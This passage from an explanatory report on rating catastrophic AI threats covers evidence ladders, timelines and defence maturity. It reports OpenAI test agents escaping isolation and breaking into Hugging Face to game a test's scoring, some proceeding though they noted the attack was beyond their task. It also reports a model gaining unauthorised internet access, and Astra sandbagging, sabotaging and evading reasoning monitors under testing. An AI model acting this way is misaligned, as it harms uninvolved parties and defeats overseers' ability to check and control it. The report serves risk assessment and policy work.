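The AI group did better on other measures. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

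Biological misuse therefore stays on rung 2, with some signs of rung 3. The trial probably rules out very large effects, but only for novices like these using models now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models might help more, and better-trained users might get more out of them. But a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Nobody knows whether, on balance, AI would help a real attacker more or less than it helped the participants.

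The case also shows a flaw in the ladder. Raters use the highest rung a threat has reached, so an experiment that fails to find an effect can never move the threat down. If 10,000 people had taken part and AI had made no difference, biological misuse would still be on rung 2 because of the written tests. Raters should note negative and inconclusive results next to the rung.

Gomez and colleagues list an alleged ricin plot as a near miss, but it doesn't support a higher rating here. Ricin is a poison that doesn't spread from person to person, so the plot is evidence for a different and smaller threat.

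### Unauthorised action by AI agents: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet and mostly from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation and, without direction from any person, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

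Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They appear to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. Many already had the required answer but reasoned that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others stopped.

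The basic facts are well supported, partly because OpenAI had strong reasons to prefer that they weren't true. The explanations are less certain. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators concentrated on one week and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report, which was outside their scope.

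The intrusion puts unauthorised action by AI agents on rung 4, a real incident with little damage. It began as a test, which would have meant rung 3, but it did real harm to a company that had no part in the test. It counts as an incident under the OECD's definitions, though probably not a serious one. It is not an isolated case, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

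OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot". Several outside experts said the models seemed to have crossed the company's own Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI later began rewriting the policy that contains this threshold.

The incident is evidence against the claims that AI agents won't attack anyone unless a person tells them to and that developers can rely on isolating them. It is much weaker evidence that agents would cause mass deaths or keep control against determined resistance, because these agents were pursuing a test score and did little damage.

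Suppose a rater thinks that a catastrophe would require agents to escape their developer's control and then cause mass deaths. Before the incident, the rater gave an escape a 20% chance and mass deaths a 1% chance if agents escaped, for a total of 0.2%. If the incident makes an escape look almost certain, the total rises to about 1%. This fivefold increase is a good reason to act, but nearly all the remaining doubt is now about whether escaped agents would cause mass deaths, for which there is still little more than argument.

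OpenAI ran these tests without many of the protections it uses in its public products. When it ran a similar test with the public version's instructions and software, agents attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. It also says that its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the intrusion. These findings come from the company's own tests, made with hindsight. They suggest that public products are less dangerous, though safeguards only help if companies turn them on. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen disallowed internet access in late May, but nobody understood what it meant.

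### Why weak evidence does not mean low probability

The absence of an AI-caused catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. The calculation that gave an upper limit of 63% on the annual chance after three years without a recorded event gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26% after ten, again at the 95% level and only if the annual chance stays constant. Ruling out an annual chance of 1% would take about 298 such years. These figures also assume that observers notice every event. If they notice only half, ten years without a recorded event are consistent with an annual chance of up to about 52%.

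Ten years without a catastrophe are fairly good evidence against high estimates of annual risk, but they barely help a rater choose between the smaller estimates that most people argue about. Suppose a rater starts out equally unsure between an annual chance of 20% and one of 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 11% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so the rater should then give the 20% estimate only about an 11% chance of being right. If the choice is instead between 1% and 0.1%, the probabilities are about 90% and 99%, and the rater's confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

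### Whether to wait for evidence

People disagree about what governments and companies should do while the evidence for a threat is still weak. Some want them to act only on demonstrated harm. One argument for this is that almost any technology could in theory lead to disaster, and rules against imagined disasters have real costs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower argument in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). People can estimate the chance of a rare disaster from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction through AI has no past cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose basing policy on such probabilities and prefer measures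 that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell respond to calls for more evidence by arguing that a high standard of proof favours inaction. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies also control much of the information that outsiders would need to prove a danger. Casper and colleagues want early regulation to focus on producing evidence, for example by making companies disclose more about their systems and letting independent researchers examine them.

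The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, harm may occur before defences are in place.

The dilemma is worse when small events are less likely to come before large ones. If small events are ten times as common as large ones, the chance that the first event is large is 1 in 11, so a government that waits for the first event will usually get a warning from a small one. Unauthorised actions by AI agents seem to fit this pattern so far. Engineered viruses may not, because an outbreak of a virus that spreads well doesn't stay small, and failed attempts that could serve as a warning may remain secret. For a threat of that kind, the first documented serious harm could be the catastrophe itself.

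Gomez and colleagues found that existing laws mostly call for a response only after harm has occurred, even when this approach suits the threat badly. Under California's law on frontier AI, as they read it, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They propose that officials respond before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and either the cause or the damage is hidden. Public health has worked this way for years. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, whether or not anyone has died.

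The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A rule that requires companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face would be useful even if catastrophe is very unlikely, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and it would produce the evidence that Casper and colleagues want. The two sides disagree mainly about expensive measures, such as a long halt to development. The case for waiting is stronger for those measures, though people who recommend waiting should also have to defend their own guess about how likely catastrophe is.

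### Score or confidence

A scheme can add the evidence rating to a threat's score, so that documented threats rank higher, or report it beside the score as a statement of confidence. Adding it has some appeal because it stops speculative threats from filling the top of the list. This approach also has a precedent in cybersecurity, where a flaw can score higher once attackers have working tools to exploit it.

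For catastrophic threats, adding the evidence score to the severity score gives bad results. Suppose a pandemic made with AI help has a severity of 5 and is on rung 2 for evidence, while deepfake fraud has a severity of 3 and is on rung 6. The totals are 7 and 9, so fraud ranks first, mainly because it happens all the time. Raters would also count the same facts twice, since anyone who raised their likelihood estimate after the Hugging Face intrusion has already used that evidence. And a company could keep a threat's score down by not testing for it.

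A separate confidence label avoids these problems. It can also show likelihood and confidence moving in opposite directions, which a single score can't. For example, if a much larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues found no benefit from AI, the estimated likelihood of biological misuse by novices should fall and confidence in that estimate should rise.

Mengesha and colleagues report confidence separately, following practice in climate science and medicine. In the chatbot case, they conclude with medium confidence that the harm per conversation is falling. They base that confidence level on the weaker of the two estimates behind the conclusion. They give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree on one. Many likelihood ratings for catastrophic AI threats would probably fail that test, and leaving them blank would be more honest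 than entering a 3 out of 5.

For the two cases above, the entries might look like this:

| Threat | Highest rung | Confidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices use AI to make a dangerous pathogen | 2 | Low | No laboratory trial large enough to measure the effect |
| AI agents take harmful actions that nobody authorised | 4 | High | How often it happens with full safeguards |
| Such agents cause mass deaths | 1 | Low | Any evidence about the steps between an intrusion and mass deaths |

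The last column is often the most useful because it describes which test is missing. When a threat is severe and confidence is low, a funder's next step is usually to pay for that test.

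## Timeline: when the threat arrives and how long preparation takes

A laboratory trial can take a year to run, and building a defence can take much longer. Whether there is time for either depends on when the threat arrives. A scheme might record that as a single entry, such as "2 to 5 years", but raters could agree on the entry while thinking of three different intervals:

- The time until the dangerous capability exists, for example until AI models can guide a novice through making a virus.
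- The time from first use to full harm. An attack on a power grid might do most of its damage in a day, a virus might take months to spread around the world, and a gradual loss of human influence could take decades.
- The lead time, which is how long people need to develop an adequate defence and put it in place.

Imminence covers only the time until the capability exists. The time from first use to full harm, which is close to what Klinke and Renn call the delay effect, determines whether preparation can wait for the first case. If the harm takes ten years to build up and the defence takes six months, a government can start after the first case and still prevent most of the damage, but if the harm takes a day, the defence has to be ready beforehand. The EU's code of practice similarly lists high velocity among the features of systemic risks.

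### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice* (2020), Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord argues for giving priority, other things being equal, to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp.

Ord puts early risks first because people can deal with later ones later, when they will probably have more money and more helpers. People can also see more clearly what to do about a risk that is close, so their work is less likely to be misdirected. Ord also prioritizes sudden risks, because they give the public and governments less time to react than a slow risk like climate change. He prioritizes sharp risks as well, which are unlikely to come with warning shots, or smaller disasters that alert people before the large one.

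Soon and sudden correspond to the first two intervals. Sharpness affects when people begin to prepare, since many won't start without a warning, but it isn't itself a length of time. It is also separate from how far away a threat is. The forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that a technology can arrive in many small steps or a few big jumps, however distant it is. Small steps give people more chances to notice the danger. A dangerous capability that is two years away but arrives gradually might catch fewer people unprepared than one that is ten years away and arrives all at once.

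Ord's criteria can conflict, and he gives no rule for weighing them. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants wrote for a red-teaming exercise, describes a hypothetical argument between two people over priorities. One puts AI first because it is the most probable risk and is sharp, while the other puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner. The critique raises the question of how they could settle this without each picking the criterion that suits the answer they already favour.

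Adding the lead time settles part of the argument, because it shows whether "sooner" matters in a given case. A threat three years away is alarming if the defence takes five years to prepare, and much less so if it takes three months. The two people may still disagree about how likely and how severe each threat is.

### Imminence and urgency

Urgency is how soon work on the defence has to begin, so a threat can be imminent but not urgent if the defence takes little time to prepare. The slack is the time left before the threat arrives minus the lead time for preparing the defence.

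| | Threat P | Threat Q |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it arrives | 3 | 6 |
| Years of preparation needed | 1 | 8 |
| Slack in years | 2 | −2 |

P ranks first by imminence, but people can wait two years to start on its defence and still be protected in time. Q ranks first by slack, because people should have started on its defence two years ago. If they start today, they will be unprotected against Q from year 6 to year 8, and each further year of delay adds another unprotected year.

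These figures assume that the full harm occurs as soon as the threat arrives. If Q's harm instead took five years to build up and people could still halt it at the end, they would need the defence by year 11 and would have three years of slack. This is the most optimistic case, because a defence that arrives in year 11 would not help anyone harmed before then.

Even though Q is more urgent and has negative slack, a single team should sometimes work on P first. Suppose only one team exists and the two threats are equally dangerous. If it deals with P first, P's defence is ready in year 1 and Q's in year 9, which leaves three years without protection against Q. If it deals with Q first, Q's defence is ready in year 8 and P's in year 9, which leaves two years without protection against Q and six against P. The team should therefore start with P. Q's negative slack is a reason to hire a second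 team now, which would cut the total time without protection to two years.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord also gives a reason against starting early, which is that distant threats are harder to foresee clearly. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find that it was the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

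Ord weighs this against what he calls serial depth. Some work has stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end can't make up for a late start. He was unsure how much this matters, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

So raters should ask why Q needs eight years. If the reason is that only a few people work on the defence, more money later could shorten the lead time, and waiting is less risky than it looks from the slack alone. If the defence needs a new method, then a trial, then a law and finally new factories, money can't shorten the lead time nearly as much. Even then, it may be enough to start only the first stage now, which is often research that would show whether the threat is real.

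### How the window changes the rating

Many surveys ask how serious a threat will be within a fixed period, such as the five years in the Delphi study, rather than when it will arrive. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* uses more than one period. Its survey of over 1,300 experts covers 33 risks, including war, recession and extreme weather.

| Period | Question | Rank of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" |
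|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Which risk is most likely to trigger a global crisis this year? | 8th |
| Next two years | How severe will the impact be? | 30th |
| Next ten years | How severe will the impact be? | 5th |

The 2026 ranking of AI comes from a different question than the two-year and ten-year rankings, so the three rankings don't show that experts expect the danger to fade after this year and then return. For 2026, each respondent chose one risk, and 4% chose AI, so a little over 50 people were enough to put it in eighth place. The two-year and ten-year rankings come from the same question, so they are comparable, and AI rises further between them than any other risk.

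Experts may see more danger from AI before 2028 than its 30th place suggests. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either consider the risk relatively distant or count it under other headings. AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranks second over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranks sixth. A rater who used the 30th place to judge how soon AI threats will arrive would miss any AI harm that respondents counted under another heading. The report also came out in January 2026, six months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

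A survey's probability for one time window can be converted to another if the annual chance is assumed to be constant. Suppose a panel gives a threat a 20% chance within five years. The annual chance is then 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4.4%, which gives 8.5% over two years and 36% over ten. On the small risk matrix described earlier, 4.4% a year is "possible", but a reader who mistook the 20% for an annual figure would enter "likely".

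A constant rate is a reasonable model for a dam that stays much the same from year to year. It is a poor one for AI threats, because models become more capable and cheaper and more people get access to them. In some cases the capability doesn't exist yet, so the chance is zero until it does. Better defences could also push the chance down. All three patterns below are consistent with a 20% chance over five years:

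| Pattern | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annual chance is always 4.4% | 8.5% | 20% | 36% |
| The annual chance roughly doubles each year, from 0.7% to 10.9%, then stays level | 2.1% | 20% | 55% |
| No chance for three years, then 10.6% a year | 0% | 20% | 54% |

Raters can't tell from a single five-year estimate whether the yearly chance is constant or growing. If it doubles every year, someone who assumes a constant rate will overstate the danger over two years by a factor of four and understate it over ten. A survey should therefore ask about at least two windows. If a panel answers 2% for two years and 20% for five, it expects the danger to grow, and anyone planning a defence can see roughly how long they have before it does.

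### How quickly ratings go stale

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings of its own models show how quickly a rating can become outdated. In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below its High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. The next model in the series also stayed below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High because the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, which meant the ability couldn't be ruled out.

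On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for Astra. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating after further tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took over a hardened operating system. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws.

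The first Critical rating came just under seven months after the first High rating. Since the February rating was a precaution, it may be fairer to count to the precautionary statement in August, which makes the gap six months. A company that reviewed its ratings every February would have kept using "High" for about five months after it stopped being true.

These dates are a rough guide to how fast the danger grew, because a model just above a threshold can be nearly the same as one just below it. On two of the three tests, GPT-5.3-Codex barely differed from its predecessor, matching it on hacking puzzles and scoring 90% instead of 87% on exploiting flaws in web applications.

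The tests and the scale also go out of date. Astra scored 100% on one public test of exploit writing, so that test cannot measure further improvement. Because OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. The levels may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its policy, and a "Critical" rating from 2026 may not mean the same thing as one from 2028. A record should therefore also include the edition of the scale.

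Other threats change more slowly. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), four years after his book, Ord judged that the danger from climate change was falling and that the danger of nuclear war had risen. A yearly review would have been frequent enough to catch both changes.

In the Astra case, OpenAI took 25 days from its August warning to decide that its safeguards were strong enough for release. It could decide that quickly because it was improving safeguards it had been building since at least February, and because it judged the result itself. Those safeguards cover only OpenAI's own models. If another developer's model gains the same abilities without them, the main defence is to repair the vulnerable software. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux's maintainers have to fix these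 flaws and millions of users then have to install the fixes, which is likely to take much longer than 25 days.

### Forecasts for advanced AI

For threats that depend on more capable systems, raters often rely on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years.

Part of the difference comes from definitions. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, Lee (2026) notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050, but for a demanding definition, under which AI outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. Because the forecasts don't share a definition,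 both could turn out to be right.

Differing definitions can't fully explain the disagreement, because people who share a definition disagree too. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when to expect a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but a larger one seems unlikely to show a consensus.

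Individual forecasters also revise their estimates. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and later that year he suggested 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported. The late end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in less than a year. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so a rater shouldn't treat every public forecast as neutral.

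Recent experience gives some reason to favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short test, and *A critique of The Precipice* claims there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

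Raters can rate most threats without settling when AGI will arrive. They should use the date of the specific capability each threat requires, which may be much earlier. Astra, for example, reached Critical in cybersecurity while researchers were still arguing about whether AGI was two or twenty years away.

When a threat depends on AGI, the full range of possible arrival dates matters more than the midpoint. Suppose a defence takes three years to build. If AGI arrives in two years, a defence started today would be a year late. If it arrives in 24 years, there are 21 years to spare. The average of the two dates is 13 years away, which would suggest there is no hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time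 than that, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. This is another reason to start early on cheap defences that help in many scenarios.

### What to record

A timeline rating should include the date on which someone made it, a range for each interval, and the events that would prompt a review. A hypothetical entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers use AI to shut down a region's power grid for weeks |
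| Date of rating | 1 October 2026 |
| Time until the capability exists | 1 to 6 years |
| Time from first use to full harm | Hours to days |
| Lead time for the defence | 2 to 4 years |
| Slack | −3 to 4 years |
| Events that trigger a review | A developer raises a model's cyber rating; an AI agent enters a grid operator's systems; anyone releases the weights of a comparable model |
| Review no later than | 1 April 2027 |

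The slack ranges from −3 years in the worst case (1 − 4) to 4 years in the best (6 − 2), and the true value probably lies well inside that range. Because the low end is negative, work on this defence may already be late, which readers could not tell from the arrival estimate of "1 to 6 years" alone.

Trigger events have to be things that the raters would hear about. "AI becomes able to attack power grids" is useless as a trigger, because the review is what would detect that ability. A measurement can work better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base shared safety limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models scored below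 about 0.8 on a logarithmic version of the measure, and that it expects more between 0.68 and 0.70. A rater could schedule a review for when a model reaches 0.72.

But Pachocki concedes that a model can become more capable by reasoning at greater length without its perplexity falling, and that developers measure perplexity on different data. A dangerous model could therefore appear without setting off the trigger, so the last row includes a fixed date. Because this threat moved up a level in under seven months, that date should be no more than about six months away.

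## Mitigation maturity: which defences exist and which are still unknown

Mitigation maturity measures how far the defences against a threat have moved from an idea to tested and widely used practice. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose a level in under seven months. When a threat grows that quickly, developers may have time to switch on an existing defence, but probably not to invent one.

### A ladder for defences

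The illustrative scale below works like NASA's readiness levels for new technology. To reach a rung, a defence must also meet the descriptions of all the rungs below it. A filter that every company uses but skilled attackers easily get past is therefore on rung 4, not rung 6.

| Rung | State of the defence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows an approach that might work | Getting a dangerous model's weights back from thousands of private computers |
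| 2 | Someone has proposed an approach | A method for showing that a highly capable model would never work against its developer |
| 3 | It works in the laboratory | A detector that picks out lies by models that researchers trained to lie |
| 4 | Some developers use it | Automated monitoring of what AI agents write while they reason |
| 5 | It holds up when skilled attackers try hard to defeat it | A misuse filter that paid testers fail to get past in months of trying |
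| 6 | Nearly everyone uses it and outsiders check it | Standard encryption of stored data, which independent laboratories certify |

A threat usually has several defences, and rating it by the most mature one can be misleading. Encryption is on rung 6, but it doesn't stop an employee who has the key from copying a model's weights. Raters should therefore list the routes to harm and give the threat the rung of its least protected route. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI also picks a safeguard for each plausible route to severe harm, along with a way to measure how well the safeguard works and the result it has to achieve.

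A rung doesn't show what is wrong with a defence, and different problems need different solutions. Raters should therefore also record whether anyone knows how to build the defence, whether it works, whether it is widely used, and whether it will keep working when models improve.

| Defence | Does anyone know how? | Does it work today? | Do people use it? | Would it survive more capable models? |
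|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Yes | Mostly | Some suppliers do | Only if screeners can recognise dangerous sequences that AI has newly designed |
| Monitoring an agent's written reasoning | Yes | Often | Some developers do | Doubtful |
| Relying on a model being too weak to do the harm | Yes | Only for weak models | Every developer has | No |
| Getting leaked weights back | No | – | – | – |

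A model's limited capabilities can serve as a defence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to build it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. This defence had worked every time, but a rater who judged it highly mature on that record would have been badly wrong about 2026.

### When nobody has specified a defence

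OpenAI's 2025 policy gives examples of defences for models that reach its High level of capability, but not for those that reach Critical. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company requires security controls. It also requires safeguards against misuse before public release and, before large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. An appendix gives examples of each. For Critical, the policy offers only a commitment to halt further development. The same gap exists in all three areas that OpenAI tracks most closely (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself).

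OpenAI had therefore defined a danger before it could specify the safeguards against it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, describes the three areas as established ones with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". That may have been fair at the High capability level, but it can't have been at Critical. Raters should therefore rate mitigation maturity at each capability level, not for a whole area such as cybersecurity.

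The halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and a specification alone would only be on rung 2. But the policy also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while OpenAI develops a Critical model, so a written plan shouldn't be enough to resume work.

The commitment faced its first test in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, while jobs that already met the new standards could go ahead. Most of the new measures were stricter versions of familiar ones, such as better isolation, tighter network limits and more monitoring. The monitoring added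 about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The missing defences against cyberattacks were therefore partly a matter of engineering and money, and were better understood than the 2025 policy implied.

It is unclear whether they were good enough. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since said it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

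If a defence against a threat is known but little used, it needs to be adopted more widely. For example, an attacker can buy from any DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders, so a law that makes every supplier screen would help much more than another paper on screening methods.

If a threat has no known defence to adopt, people can look for one or hold back from building the dangerous system. Restraint is always possible, but it can have its own adoption problem, because one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on. For example, OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

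### What companies' policies contain

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed measurement of companies' planned defences. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one it covers in an exemplary way.

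Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its peers would score 54%. The scores for defences varied greatly with the type of defence:

| Type of defence | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft or escape of a model | 74% (Amazon) | 0% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 40% (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | 10% |
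| Measures against loss of control | 30% (OpenAI) | 0% |

Defences against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6%, although this threat could be among the hardest to reverse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow security practices from the rest of the computer industry, whereas they have no comparable precedent for deploying AI safely.

Companies also tended to promise to develop defences without saying what those defences would be. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest level of concern for misbehaviour, but did not describe those approaches or say when they might be ready. Anthropic committed to developing an affirmative case that its future models are safe, without a plan for doing so. This may reflect all that anyone knows, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether a company is prepared. Such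 a promise reaches rung 2 of the ladder at most. Measurable targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them, were even rarer, and no company scored above 10% for setting one.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem by comparing the typical policy with a combination of the best provisions. For governance, which includes risk committees and audits, the combined provisions would score 75%, but the median policy scores 20%. This looks like an adoption problem, because good practices exist and most companies haven't taken them up. For analysing risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable, even the combined provisions reach only 39%. This suggests an innovation problem, where nobody has yet worked out what good practice is. A funder could use the same comparison to choose between paying for advocacy and paying for research.

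The scores rate companies' written policies rather than the defences they have in place. A company with strong safeguards would score badly if its policy were thin, and a company would score well for a detailed policy even if it ignored it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. The criteria also check only whether a policy describes a measure, not whether the measure is any good. SaferAI helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its policy, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to give G42's ranking less weight. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that was scored, and the new version drops its commitment to pause unilaterally.

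The International AI Safety Report 2026 looks at technical safeguards directly and is a little more positive, describing them as improving but still limited. Attackers now have more trouble getting harmful answers out of models, though they sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers can make a system more robust by layering several safeguards. Together, the two assessments put most misuse safeguards on rung 4, since developers use them but determined people can still get past them.

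### Monitoring gets harder

A defence's maturity rating can also fall. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run automated monitors over this text to catch a model that is about to cheat or break a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out.

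In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described monitoring a model's chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted when Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

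These results mainly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, and they aren't evidence that it does so unprompted. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which is encouraging. But if the flags depended on reading the models' reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Astra may well behave better than Sol, but OpenAI is now less able to check.

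Monitoring of written reasoning stays on rung 4 of the maturity ladder because developers still use it, but it is now further from rung 5. Unlike ratings on the evidence ladder for threats, which can only rise, maturity ratings must be able to fall, so raters should note which model a rating applies to and review it when a new one comes out.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. By December 2026 OpenAI was proposing shared limits on capability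 and wanted the conditions for passing the lowest limit to focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

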